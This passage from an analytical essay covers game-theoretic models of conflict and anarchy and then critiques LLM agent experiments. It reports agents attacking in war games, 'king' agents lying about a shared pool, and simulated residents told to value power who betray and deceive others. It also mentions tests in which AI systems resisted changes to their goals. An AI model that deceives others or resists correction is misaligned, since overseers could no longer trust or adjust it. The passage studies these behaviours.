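Each rival ends up with very little in both the market and the contest. In the market, the buyers receive what the sellers give up, and the total gain approaches its maximum, but in the contest nobody receives the resources that go into fighting. So even if each of a hundred rivals has little power, it doesn't follow that the outcome is good for anyone.

As with two rivals, lower decisiveness reduces the waste. At m = 0.5, a hundred rivals spend 49.5 in total instead of 99. With a hundred rivals, the formula holds only up to a decisiveness of about m = 1.01, compared with m = 2 for two. Above that limit, some of the hundred would do better to drop out.

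The result is worse when the rivals fight over their own output. *Production Conflict Models* points out that each new agent then adds both a producer and a fighter. Suppose n agents face the earlier choice between producing and arming, each with R units of resources, of which it puts g into arms. At m = 1, the same balance between a larger share and a smaller pool now requires

((n − 1)/n) / g = 1 / (n(R − g))

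which gives

g = R × (n − 1)/n

If each agent starts with 50 units, two agents receive 25 each, as before. Ten agents put 90% of their resources into arms and receive 5 each, and a hundred put 99% into arms and receive 0.5 each. The pool contains 50 units in every case, so a hundred agents together produce only as much as one agent could if it didn't need arms. Lower decisiveness helps little when there are many agents. At m = 0.5, a hundred agents still put 98% into arms.

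Under Hirshleifer's condition, anarchy lasts only if incomes stay above a survival minimum, which also limits the number of agents. If each agent needs 10 units to live, the common pool can support at most five.

### When conflicts are local

These formulas assume that all agents contest one common pool containing everything they produce. Few real conflicts are like that. Suppose the hundred agents live in 50 isolated valleys, two to a valley. Each agent then has one rival and puts half of its resources into arms, however many valleys there are. The n in the formulas is the number of agents who can reach the same pool, which may be far smaller than the population.

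For the same reason, a new road or a longer-range weapon can do great damage. If it joined the 50 valleys into one common pool, the share of resources going into arms would rise from 50% to 99%, even though nobody had become greedier. A local winner may also grow strong enough to attack the next valley, so an analyst should check whether the conflicts will stay local.

*The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 2006) describes a form of anarchy in which the number of rivals does not matter. People choose to be peasants or bandits. In the paper's simplest example, a peasant who spends a share x of the time guarding the harvest produces 1 − x and keeps a share x of it, or x(1 − x). This amount is highest at x = ½, so the peasant ends up with ¼ of what full-time work would produce in safety. The bandits divide the rest of the harvest, and people change occupation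 until both yield the same amount, which happens when half of the population are bandits.

Total output is a quarter of its potential, whether there are ten people or ten thousand. With a hundred people in a common pool, it would be 1% of its potential. The outcomes differ because a peasant's defences work against whichever bandit turns up and do not have to match the arms of the whole population.

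### Free-riding on resistance

A strong agent can also be safer from resistance when it has more subjects. Suppose it takes 10 units from each subject. A subject who resists gives up 3 units and reduces the total taken by 20, which all the subjects share equally. With four subjects, the resister saves 5 units and gains 2 overall. With ten, the resister saves only 2 and loses 1 overall, although the ten together would gain 17. An individual gains by resisting only if there are at most six subjects.

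Mancur Olson made the general argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Konrad and Skaperdas apply it to peasants who can defend themselves together, for example with a militia or a wall. In a village of k peasants, one who spends time on joint defence gives up all of that time but receives only 1/k of the benefit. In one of their examples, a peasant keeps a share x + √z of the harvest, where x is the share of time the peasant spends on private defence and z is the average share that villagers spend on joint defence.

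Everyone would do best if each peasant spent 25% of their time on joint defence, which would leave each with 0.39 instead of 0.25. If each peasant decides alone, two peasants each spend about 6% of their time on joint defence and get 0.35. In a village of ten, each spends 0.25% and gets 0.27. In a village of a hundred, joint defence almost disappears and each peasant gets barely more than 0.25.

Sometimes one resister is enough to protect everybody, a situation game theorists call a volunteer's dilemma. Suppose a subject who stands up to the strong agent loses 1 by doing so but spares every subject a loss of 1.5. A subject who acts gains 0.5, while one who waits gains 1.5 if someone else acts and nothing otherwise. In the equilibrium where every subject acts with the same probability, acting and waiting must have the same expected gain, so the chance that someone else acts is one third. The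 chance that nobody acts is then 44% with two subjects, 64% with ten and 66% with a hundred. Resistance becomes less likely as the number of subjects grows, even though the benefit to each person stays the same.

People do not always follow this logic. Barcelo and Capraro (2015), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, found that larger groups cooperated more in a public goods game but less in a many-player prisoner's dilemma. *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes* reports experiments with groups of 4, 20 and 40. When the temptation to free-ride grew with group size, the groups of 20 cooperated less, but the groups of 40 did not. These results cast doubt on any simple rule about group size, but the players faced no strong agent, so the results don't show how people under a ruler would respond.

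### One player's control over a large group

A single agent may still have influence in a large group if the same people meet repeatedly. *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas* (Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues, 2014) extended Press and Dyson's work on extortion from two players to any number.

One of the games is a public goods game. In each round, every member of a group can put 1 unit into a fund. The organiser multiplies the contributions by r and divides the result equally among all n members. If r is between 1 and n, the group does best when everyone contributes, but each member does better in any single round by keeping their unit.

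The extortion factor now compares the extortioner's gain with the other members' average gain. The highest factor that one player can enforce is

(n − 1)r / ((n − 1)r − n)

if the denominator is positive. Otherwise there is no limit. With r = 1.5, extortion has no limit in groups of two or three. The highest factor is 9 in a group of four, 3.9 in a group of ten and about 3.1 in a group of a hundred. One player's control therefore shrinks with numbers but does not vanish, since the factor never falls below 3. It shrinks further when contributions are more productive. At r = 3, the highest factor in a very large group is about 1.5. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* reaches the same conclusion about both influences.

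Players can regain control by forming an alliance that follows a joint strategy. In the public goods game, an alliance can extort without limit if it includes at least (r − 1)/r of the group. This minimum is a third of the group at r = 1.5 and two thirds at r = 3, regardless of group size. A smaller alliance may be able to fix the outsiders' average payoff. At r = 1.5, one player can do this in a group of up to six, but a group of 100 requires an alliance of 20.

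Alliances have less control in the volunteer's dilemma, where Hilbe and colleagues show that even a large alliance cannot extort without limit. An outsider can always volunteer and receive the benefit minus the cost of volunteering, so no threat can push the outsider's payoff below that amount.

Extortion may not be the best strategy for a self-interested alliance. Hilbe and colleagues simulated groups of seven at r = 3, in which the outsiders followed randomly chosen strategies. Extortionate alliances had the largest lead over the outsiders, but sufficiently large generous alliances, which accept a larger share of any loss, earned the most. Extortioners who retaliate against outsiders also hurt their own allies. In these simulations, a self-interested agent would therefore choose generosity once its alliance was large enough, although a dominator would choose extortion.

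These results assume that the game goes on indefinitely and that the future counts as much as the present. In *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs*, Govaert (2019) extends these results to players who discount the future and derives how high the discount factor must be for a player to exert a given kind of control.

### Merging into groups

Rivals could reduce the waste of fighting among many by merging until only a few are left, but outsiders often gain more from a merger than its members do. Suppose ten rivals compete for a prize of 100, each with a net gain of 1. If two of them merge and act as one, nine rivals remain, each with a net gain of 1.23. The merged pair had 2 between them before, so they lose by merging while the others gain. The members gain only if at least eight of the ten merge. Similarly, in the Cournot market, at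 least nine of ten sellers would have to merge to gain from it.

Merging may still benefit rivals in other ways, such as by letting them defend themselves jointly with fewer resources. Members of a group may also keep making their own decisions, as in a model by Garfinkel and Skaperdas. Each member decides how much to contribute to the fight against other groups, and the members of the winning group then fight over the prize among themselves. The table applies the model to 12 people and a prize of 100. The last column shows the results if group members can instead commit to sharing the prize equally.

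| Group size | Total spent on fighting | Total if members share equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 92 |
| 2 | 71 | 42 |
| 3 | 75 | 25 |
| 4 | 79 | 17 |
| 6 | 85 | 8 |
| 12 | 92 | 0 |

Groups reduce fighting because their members free-ride. Each member uses its own resources to contribute but has to share the prize or fight over it later, so everyone contributes less. Free-riding weakens attacks as well as resistance to a strong agent. But if members cannot agree on how to share, larger groups only replace fighting between groups with fighting within them, and a single group of 12 wastes as much as 12 separate individuals. The benefit of uniting everyone therefore depends on how well the group settles its internal disputes.

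Members also have a reason to leave. Suppose four people have formed two pairs, and each person has a net gain of 9.4. If one pair splits up, its two former members fight so hard that the remaining pair gives up, and each of the two has a net gain of 25. But the remaining pair would then split up too, and all four would get 6.25. A person will therefore leave for the immediate gain unless they foresee that the other pair would also split up.

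### Protectors who tax

Hobbes's remedy for anarchy was a ruler, and a self-interested ruler can have a reason to limit theft. Suppose farmers would produce 100 if they were safe from theft, but only 100 × (1 − t) if they expect to lose a share t of their output. A ruler who takes that share receives 100t(1 − t), which is highest at t = ½. Output is then 50, and the ruler and the farmers get 25 each. A passing bandit has no such reason to take less, because someone else will rob the farmers next year.

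If n bandits rob the same farmers and each decides what share to take, the algebra is the same as in the Cournot market. But adding rivals now reduces what farmers produce instead of lowering the price that buyers pay. Together the bandits take n/(n + 1) of the output, and output falls to 100/(n + 1), or 33 with two bandits, 9 with ten and 1 with a hundred.

Martin McGuire and Mancur Olson developed the case for the single ruler in 1996. They described such a ruler as a "stationary bandit" with an "encompassing interest" in the country's output, who taxes moderately and provides public goods. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe several objections. Roads make it easier for rebels to reach the capital, and trade and education create people who may demand a share of power, so a ruler may block growth to stay in office. A ruler strong enough to take everything also cannot credibly promise to take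 less.

Konrad and Skaperdas give an example in which a ruler leaves peasants worse off than bandits did. Peasants who spend a share x of their time on defence can keep a share x of their harvest from bandits, but only x² from the ruler, who is better organised. Under the ruler they spend two thirds of their time on defence, and each ends up with 0.15 units of output instead of 0.25. Even without bandits, total output can be lower than under anarchy if the ruler needs more than a sixth of the population as an elite corps.

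In Konrad and Skaperdas's main model, anyone can become a lord, so a profitable position attracts competitors. Lords hire guards to keep bandits out, and warriors to take territory from each other. Suppose there are 1,000 people, each lord needs an elite corps of 10, and lords can extract exactly as much from a peasant as bandits can. If joint defence is as effective as in the village example, one guard for every four peasants gives complete protection from bandits. The lord then takes 0.25 from each peasant, of which about 0.06 goes to guards. The lords compete for the rest in an n-player contest with m = 1.

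| Lords | Peasants | Total output | Each peasant gets | Each lord gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only bandits | 500 | 250 | 0.25 | – |
| 1 | 791 | 396 | 0.25 | 146 |
| 2 | 602 | 301 | 0.25 | 26 |
| 3 | 553 | 276 | 0.25 | 9 |
| 5 | 511 | 255 | 0.25 | 1.3 |

If a sixth lord entered, each lord would get less than a peasant, so entry stops at five. With five lords, nearly a third of the population are warriors and output is almost as low as under anarchy. Konrad and Skaperdas prove that this happens more generally when anyone can become a lord. Peasants gain nothing in any row, because every lord leaves them only what they could have kept from bandits.

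This result depends on peasants being unable to leave. If they could move to another lord, the lords would have to compete for them by lowering taxes. Some economic historians credit this kind of competition with the rise of the West. Konrad and Skaperdas accept that such competition exists today but argue that rulers have more often fought over people who had nowhere else to go.

Self-governing villages would be better for the peasants, but they have trouble surviving among lords. With two lords in the example above, a village would have to spend about three eighths of its time matching their warriors. In a village of ten, each person would end up with about 0.11, less than half of what a lord's peasant gets. Konrad and Skaperdas found no example in which such a village could last, though they do not rule one out. They also leave out the institutions of modern representative democracy.

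### A jungle without waste

Anarchy among many agents does not have to be wasteful. In *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007), agents have a fixed ranking of strength, and a stronger agent can take anything a weaker one holds. A jungle equilibrium is a division of goods in which no agent wants anything that a weaker agent holds or that is unclaimed.

Suppose Ada is stronger than Ben, and Ben is stronger than Cleo. There are three houses, and each person can live in only one.

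| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | River | Hill | Town |
| Ben | River | Town | Hill |
| Cleo | Town | River | Hill |

Ada takes the river house. Ben would like it too but cannot take it from her, so he takes the town house, and Cleo gets the hill house. This is the only jungle equilibrium. Economists would also call it efficient, because nobody could have a better house without someone else having a worse one. Ada already has her favourite, Ben could improve only by taking hers, and Cleo could improve only by taking Ada's or Ben's. Efficiency in this sense does not measure fairness. If the ranking were reversed, Cleo would have the town house, Ben the river house and Ada the hill house, and that allocation would also be efficient.

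The same procedure works for a hundred people and a hundred houses, and nobody spends anything on fighting. The main difference from the n-player contest, in which a hundred rivals waste 99% of the prize, is that strength in the jungle is fixed, so people can't spend more to improve their chance of winning. If two equally strong people could train to become stronger, and one house were worth 100 more than the other, each would spend 25 on training, and together they would use up half the difference in value.

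Seizure must also involve no losses. If evicting someone damaged the house, both people would be better off if the weaker one left voluntarily. Rubinstein replies that a weaker agent who is sure to lose will give way without a fight, and that societies develop rituals to make relative strength clear. This holds only if everyone agrees on who is stronger.

Limits on consumption affect how much is left for others. If Ada could use all three houses, she would take them all and leave the others with nothing. This outcome would still be efficient in the technical sense, since any change would hurt her. Piccione and Rubinstein defend the limit for ordinary consumption but accept that the desire for wealth may have no limit, because wealth also brings influence and status. They add that if the limit reflects how much an agent can guard, instead of how much it can use, the equilibrium may not be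 efficient.

*No Prices No Games!* (Richter and Rubinstein, 2024) gives two cases in which the result fails even when strengths are fixed and agents lose nothing by seizing houses. In the first, Ada likes two houses equally and may occupy the one that Ben prefers. She has no reason to move and he cannot make her, even though a swap would help him without hurting her. In the second, three people live in houses around a circle, and a stronger person can force a weaker one to swap. The two strongest each want to live immediately clockwise of the other. Whichever of them is dissatisfied can always take the weakest person's place, which leaves the other dissatisfied, so the moves never end. A stable outcome therefore isn't guaranteed when agents care about their neighbours' positions as well as their own.

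A stronger agent may also use coercion to prepare for a negotiation. Houba and Luttens (2025), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box*, study pairs of agents in which the stronger can seize some goods but not others, and the two can trade afterwards. If the stronger agent seizes the goods it most wants, both agents can usually still gain from trading. A stronger agent who expects to trade may therefore seize different goods to improve its bargaining position.

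## Checking the predictions with simulated and learning agents

An equilibrium predicts behaviour only if agents reach it. Simulations can test whether they do, because an experimenter can replay the same rivalry hundreds of times and change one feature at a time. The agents may be programs that play perfectly, programs that learn by trial and error, or LLM agents. A simulation with perfect players mostly checks the algebra, while one with LLM agents tests whether the behaviour of that particular kind of agent fits the assumptions behind it.

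### Designing a test

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether LLM agents follow the paradox of power, in which a poorer rival arms as heavily as a richer one. Two agents have 100 units between them, and each divides its share between production and arms at m = 1. The analyst should vary only how the 100 units are split between the agents, and keep the contest formula, the number of rounds and the wording of the instructions the same. It also helps to write down an alternative explanation beforehand, such as that a naive agent might put half of whatever it has into arms.

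| Resources | Arms in equilibrium | Arms if each spends half |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 25 and 25 | 25 and 25 |
| 70 and 30 | 25 and 25 | 35 and 15 |
| 84 and 16 | 24 and 16 | 42 and 8 |

If the analyst tested only equal rivals, naive agents would match the theory's predictions perfectly. The test is informative only if it includes a case where the two explanations make different predictions.

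The analyst should record each agent's choices as well as the outcome, since the same war can result from one aggressive agent or from two. The agents' instructions should not recommend a strategy, because the test would then measure how well the agents follow instructions.

### Two agents with unrelated goals

In 2022, researchers used simulated agents to study how one agent's options affect another's power. They placed a "human" and an "AI" on a three-by-three grid. Both could stand on the same cell, so there were 81 arrangements. Each goal assigned a random reward to every arrangement. The human first learned how to act without the AI. The researchers then froze the human's behaviour and let the AI learn its best response, to represent an AI that learns far faster than people do.

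For each arrangement, they calculated both agents' POWER, which here means how well each did on average over many possible goals. They then calculated the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all arrangements. A correlation of 1 means whatever empowers one agent empowers the other, and a negative correlation means one tends to be powerful where the other is weak.

When both agents always had the same goal, the correlation was exactly 1. The human had the most POWER when both stood in the centre, since an AI with more options would use them for the shared goal. When the goals were unrelated, the human had more POWER if it stood in the centre and the AI was stuck in a corner. The agents valued positions competitively even though their goals were not opposed.

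A smaller example shows why. The human chooses one of three cells, expecting the AI to stay where it is. The AI then stays or moves. Each arrangement has a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

| AI's options, including staying | AI's average, unrelated goals | Human's average, unrelated goals | Average for both, same goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
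| 3 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.83 |

The human has picked an arrangement they like. If the AI moves, it replaces that arrangement with one that suits the AI, which is worth only ½ to the human on average.

This conflict depends on the assumption that each reward is assigned to an arrangement of both agents, so each agent cares where the other stands. If each cared only about its own cell and both could share cells, neither could affect the other, and each would get 0.75 from a choice of three cells.

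Forbidding overlap changes both cases. Agents that care only about their own cell now compete, because whoever moves second has only two cells to choose from and averages 0.67. In the table's example, the human can now defend itself by standing on one of the AI's three cells. This leaves the AI with two options, which lowers the AI's average from 0.75 to 0.67 and raises the human's from 0.58 to 0.63. Analysts who find competition in a simulation should therefore check whether it comes from the agents' goals or from a rule about where agents can stand.

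The human in these experiments never adapts to the AI, so the experiments show how a slow agent fares against a fast one, but not what two equally quick rivals would do.

### Does a third agent make each one more aggressive?

Experiments with LLMs allow a more direct test of rivalry among two or three agents. In the game in Chupilkin's *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), each agent attacks or does nothing in every period, and any attack ends the game. The outcomes are ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma, so an agent does worst when it does nothing while another attacks. The game lasts at most 10 periods, but the agents do not know this.

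Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time. One version added a third agent, another told the agents that there were exactly 10 periods, and another let them post public messages. Four models each played every version 20 times, 320 games in total, and all the agents in a game ran on the same model. The table gives the share of games that ended in war. The third column is a calculation explained below.

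| Model | Two agents | Three agents, if each is no more aggressive | Three agents, observed | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 88% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All | 65% | 71% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

Adding a third agent raised the war rate from 65% to 81.3%. Chupilkin attributes the increase to agents feeling more vulnerable when they have to trust more than one other. But a third agent is also one more agent that could start a war. Suppose each agent stays peaceful with the same probability, whatever the others do. Two agents kept the peace in 35% of games, so that probability is about 59% (√0.35), and three agents would keep the peace in about 21% of games (0.59³). War would then break out in about 79% of games, close to the observed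 81.3%, without any agent becoming more aggressive.

This benchmark treats the four models as one population, but they differ too much for that. Adding a third agent to two Sonnet agents that never attack should still produce no wars, and GPT-5's rate is already near its maximum. Calculating the benchmark separately for each model and averaging the results gives 71%. The observed rate is about 10 points higher, mostly because of Sonnet.

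Counting the attackers avoids the assumption that agents act independently. In the two-agent games, 79 of 160 agents (49%) attacked, compared with 149 of 240 (62%) in the three-agent games. So agents probably did become more aggressive, though the simple benchmark of 79% doesn't show it. The evidence is not strong, since the difference is only about twice its standard error. Sonnet's change from no wars in 20 games to six could also be partly luck. A model that goes to war in 14% of two-agent games has a 5% chance of having no wars in 20 games, and its three-agent benchmark would be 20%.

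Of the 29 two-agent games that stayed peaceful through the first period, only one later ended in war, compared with six of the 21 such games with three agents. A third agent seems to make peace harder to maintain as well as harder to start. One possible reason is that an agent that is 80% sure that each of two others will stay peaceful is only 64% sure that both will, if their choices are independent.

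### A known end, and messages nobody has read yet

Every game with a known end led to war, as theory predicts. Theory also predicts that war starts immediately, which happened in 60 of the 80 games. The models' written reasoning often named backward induction and worked back from period 10 to period 1. This makes the result a weaker test, because the models may have matched the game to a textbook problem and reproduced its answer. A version with an unfamiliar story and no obvious last round would be harder to solve from memory.

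The effect of messages is harder to explain. With messages, war fell from 65% to 42.5%, which Chupilkin attributes to signalling and reciprocity. But nearly all of the drop came in the first period, where wars fell from 51 to 33 before agents could read each other's messages. Perhaps the prospect of talking later made peace look more valuable, or perhaps writing a public message led the models to reason about cooperation. An experimenter could separate these explanations by telling agents that their messages are public but not delivering them.

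Another gap in the instructions is that they rank the outcomes of a period but do not make clear whether an agent collects a payoff in every period or only once. GPT-5's argument that attacking avoids the worst outcome makes sense if there is one payoff, while Sonnet's argument that an attack would sacrifice "an ongoing stream of second-best outcomes" makes sense if there are many. Different readings of the rules may therefore explain some of the difference between an apparently warlike model and an apparently peaceful one.

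### A commons with a king

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) studied what happens when one agent starts with more power than the others. Four agents share a pool of $120 for 12 rounds. In each round, an agent can take up to $30, in steps of $3, and whatever remains doubles, up to a limit of $120. The group can therefore take $60 per round, or $15 each, without shrinking a full pool. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses. An agent's payoff is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves.

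In the first version, all four agents choose at once. In the second, a "boss" moves last, after seeing what the three "workers" took, but has the same $30 limit. In the third, a "king" moves last, after three "peasants", and can take everything that is left. In the final version, the king also announces the size of the pool before the peasants choose, and may lie about it. The table gives the share of runs in which the pool survived all 12 rounds.

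| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
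| Gemma-3-27B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok-4.1 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 performed equally well until the leader's limit disappeared. Under a king, GPT-4o's pool still lasted 12 rounds, while GPT-5's lasted 3.8 on average. The main difference was in the peasants. GPT-5's peasants expected the king to take whatever they left, so they took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in 64% of their choices. GPT-4o's peasants did so in less than 1%. The kings differed less, taking 38% and 30% of what the peasants left.

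GPT-5's workers had coped well with a greedy boss. The boss took about $30 per round and the workers about $9 each, for a total of $57, just within the limit. The workers could plan for the worst case because they knew how bad it could be. With a king, they could not guarantee that the pool would survive, however little they took.

GPT-4o's restraint as king seems to come more from planning for later rounds than from concern for the peasants. In one run, its king took nothing in the first round, explaining that this would encourage the peasants to hold back. But in round 12 its kings took about $75, up from about $15 in round 11, reasoning that there was no future left to protect. A king who valued the peasants' welfare for its own sake would have had no reason to take more.

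### Was collapse the self-interested outcome?

Several models playing peasants generated arguments that taking the maximum was the rational response to a king, and o4-mini's arguments cited backward induction. Borah observes that taking the maximum is the equilibrium of a game played once. In this game the pool grows back, so taking the maximum is not the equilibrium.

In round 12, a self-interested king takes everything that is left, so the peasants take $30 each. If the pool was full, that leaves $30 for the king, and everyone gets a payoff of 10. If the peasants leave $60 in round 11, the king can take it all for a payoff of 20, which effectively ends the game, or take nothing and get 15 immediately and another 10 in round 12. A selfish king who looks just one round ahead therefore takes nothing in round 11.

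The peasants have a reason for restraint too. Suppose two of them take $30 each from a full pool in round 11. If the third does the same, the king has no reason to save the remaining $30, and the third peasant gets 10. If the third takes nothing, the king preserves the pool, and that peasant gets 15 at once and 10 in the last round. So it isn't an equilibrium for every peasant to take the maximum in round 11, even though everyone knows the game is about to end.

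GPT-4o-mini's king made a different mistake in one run, taking $72 of the remaining $78 after calculating its payoff for that round alone. Llama's agents meant to conserve the pool but did not cut back enough as it shrank. When only $30 was left, the three peasants took $9 each, although the whole group could sustainably take only $15. These collapses are evidence about how the models plan and what they expect of each other, so they don't show that self-interest alone destroys a commons with a king.

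Borah tested other explanations. Renaming the king and the peasants "Agent D" and "Agent A" made almost no difference to GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, so the models were not just acting out stories about kings. Making the models' word choices more random lowered GPT-4o's survival rate under a king from 100% to 80%, while GPT-4o-mini's stayed at zero.

Two other findings deserve more caution. Across six models, kings who could lie did so in 108 of 115 rounds, but their instructions stated that the announcement need not be true. GPT-4o's kings took $17.40 in the first round, close to the $18.16 that human kings took in an earlier laboratory experiment. But the humans played only once and had no future pool to protect, so the similar amounts may reflect different motives.

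### Telling agents to value power

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, built a simulated town called CIVA to study how agents' values affect a community. Its 25 residents, who run on GPT-4o, work in three factories and must each spend about one unit of cash per day to survive. They can also send messages, give each other cash, attack, merge factories or pay to add a new resident. The researchers changed the residents' values by adding a few sentences to their instructions. One version begins, "You value power and control over resources, people, and outcomes."

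When every resident received the power instruction, the population stayed low. Betrayal and deception became more common as more residents received it (correlation 0.87 for both). In one case, resident 15 invited resident 0 to join an attack on a third resident, then attacked resident 0 the same day. An index of cooperation relative to betrayal fell from 0.9 to 0.7.

Telling residents to reject power did not make the town safer. Zhang and colleagues estimated how far the population could fall from the level where it settles before reaching the level below which the town tends to collapse. This margin was 19 residents without any instruction and about 11 when residents were told to reject power. In the example they describe, residents cared so much about equality that they had little interest in expanding.

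For the question of self-interest, the main limitation is that the power instruction tells agents to pursue dominance, so the results cannot show whether self-interested agents would come to want it. Zhang and colleagues write that they avoided role-play, but in their template they instruct every resident, partly in capital letters, to stay in character. Agents that betray their neighbours may therefore just be following instructions.

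The rules also make aggression unusually attractive. An attack succeeds with a probability given by the difference form of the contest success function, with k = 1 and cash in place of effort. A successful attacker takes all the victim's cash and the victim disappears, while a failed attacker loses nothing. A resident with 6 units who attacks one with 8 has a 12% chance of success and gains 0.95 units on average, nearly enough to live on for a day. If we ignore the risk of later retaliation, any chance of success makes an attack worthwhile.

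Work cannot easily support everyone either. The factories can produce at most 25 units per day, which is about what the residents need. If the factories were equal and the workers spread evenly, output would be only about 17. The town's design therefore causes part of any population decline, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge when they call it a stress test. A useful follow-up would give the residents no instruction about values and vary only the penalty for a failed attack.

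The study also reports tipping points, where a small increase in the share of residents with a value leads to a large change in the outcome. For the power instruction, it reports this change at around 75%, although the appendix describes the population measure as close to zero at around 50%. The data are too limited to locate the tipping point, since these tests used 15 residents, five levels of prevalence and three runs at each level. Each resident received the instruction by chance, so at the 50% level anywhere from about 4 to 11 of the 15 might have it. Three runs are too few to average this out, so a sudden jump could come from an unusual draw. Assigning the instruction to an exact number of residents would remove this source of error without requiring more runs.

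### When LLM agents cooperate more than theory predicts

Other experiments find the opposite of excessive conflict. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents running on Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource. Each agent pays its bid and receives a proportional share. When two agents each value the whole resource at 2, this is the fixed-prize contest at m = 1, and the formula mV/4 predicts that each will bid 0.5, for a net payoff of 0.5.

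Agents told to consider only the current round converged on this equilibrium. Under another prompt, for ten rounds, they cut their bids sharply and approached the highest total payoff. In doing so, they passed up an immediate gain. If both bid 0.1, each gets 0.9, but either could get about 1.2 in a single round by raising its bid to 0.35.

However, the second prompt explained that lower bids would benefit everyone, set low bids as the goal, suggested how to signal cooperation and recommended punishing opponents who exploited it. The experiment therefore shows that Gemini can carry out such a plan, but it is weak evidence that the model would devise one itself. With a more neutral prompt that mentioned many rounds but recommended no strategy, agents changed their moves slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started.

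Yao and colleagues also describe a Cournot game in which each of two agents chooses a quantity x and earns x × (15 − total quantity). At equilibrium, each chooses 5 and earns 25. Both agents started at 5. One then cut its quantity to 4, the other followed, and by round 5 both had reached 3.75, which gives each the highest equal payoff, about 28.1. When the experimenters made one agent raise its quantity to 5.625, the other retaliated with 5. When they made it drop to 2.5, the other returned to 3.75.

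The payoffs help explain why cooperation is easier here than in Chupilkin's game. If one agent chooses 5 while the other stays at 3.75, the first earns 3.1 more than if both had cooperated. The other gets 23.4, only 1.6 less than if it had also chosen 5. Greed and fear are therefore both small, and the victim can respond in the next round. In Chupilkin's game, an attack gives its victim the worst possible outcome and ends play.

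Near the end, the agents stopped cooperating. In one run, an agent raised its quantity in round 9, and by the last round the agents were back to playing their best responses. In Yao and colleagues' model, the agents give some weight to each other's payoffs, but this weight falls to zero at the end. A self-interested agent that cooperates only for future benefits would behave the same way, so the last round is a better test of motives than the first nine. Theory predicts that cooperation between perfectly rational players would unravel from the start, so the agents cooperated more than equilibrium allows.

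Cooperation also depended on what the agents could see. In games with more than two players, they cooperated if they saw each player's move, but behaved erratically if they saw only the total. An agent can calculate its best response from the total alone, but it can't tell who broke an agreement, so it lacks the information it needs to punish others and judge what is fair.

### Few runs and older models

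Borah ran each model five times in each version of the commons game, which gives only a rough estimate of how often the pool survives. A pool with a 55% chance of surviving would last through all five runs 5% of the time, and five collapses are compatible with a survival chance of up to 45%. The runs may be even less informative than this, because Borah set the models to choose their most likely words. Some models then produced identical results every time, so their five runs are closer to one observation than five.

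Chupilkin's 20 games per model are better but still few. An experiment needs about 46 games in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the war rate from 75% to 95%. Cheap models make this affordable. But more games with the same wording will not show whether the wording caused the result. Playing the game with five or ten paraphrases would show how much the war rate changes with the wording, even though, as Chupilkin rightly argues, there is no natural population of prompts to sample from.

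Results for one model may not hold for its successor. In the main experiments, all of CIVA's residents used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In the commons game, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5, a newer and generally more capable model, cut survival under a king from 100% to zero. Zhang and colleagues found similar patterns when they repeated their tests with a model from Mistral, and Borah's five additional models also did worse on average under a king. These repeats make the broad direction of the results more credible, but the percentages are specific to the models and prompts tested.

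Most of these experiments also used the same model for every player in a game. When the commons collapsed with GPT-5, the king and the peasants both contributed to the collapse, and the totals don't show how much each did. Pairing a GPT-4o king with GPT-5 peasants, and the reverse, would show how much of the outcome comes from the agent with power and how much from the other agents' expectations of it.

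## Applying the models to one, several or many AI systems

Unlike an experiment, a real deployment has no predefined list of players. A company may run thousands of copies of one AI system, with some writing code and others checking it. Before calculating an equilibrium, an analyst has to decide which copies count as separate agents, what goals each one has, and who can enforce its promises.

### Choosing a model

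An AI that reliably does what its owner wants is not a player in its own right, so the analyst should model the owner instead. If two such systems serve rival armies, for example, the players are the armies. These systems can still cause harm, because AI systems aligned with different actors can come into conflict if those actors' interests diverge, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*.

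A system becomes a player when it pursues goals that its owner does not share, but it is not necessarily self-interested. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites tests in which AI systems resisted attempts to change their goals, but a system could do this to protect a goal of helping people. A more informative test of self-interest is whether the system gives something up to help or harm others when it can expect nothing in return.

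Current AI systems differ in how they behave in these games. In the basic war game, pairs of GPT-5 agents nearly always fought, while pairs of Sonnet agents stayed at peace. Training can also change a system's behavior, as it did for the small model that learned to shape its partner's.

Law may cover some of an AI system's relationships and not others. Courts will make a customer pay a company for its AI's work, but they won't make the company keep a promise to the AI, because they treat the AI as property. Salib and Goldstein call the relationship between the company and its AI a state of nature, even though it exists in a country with working courts.

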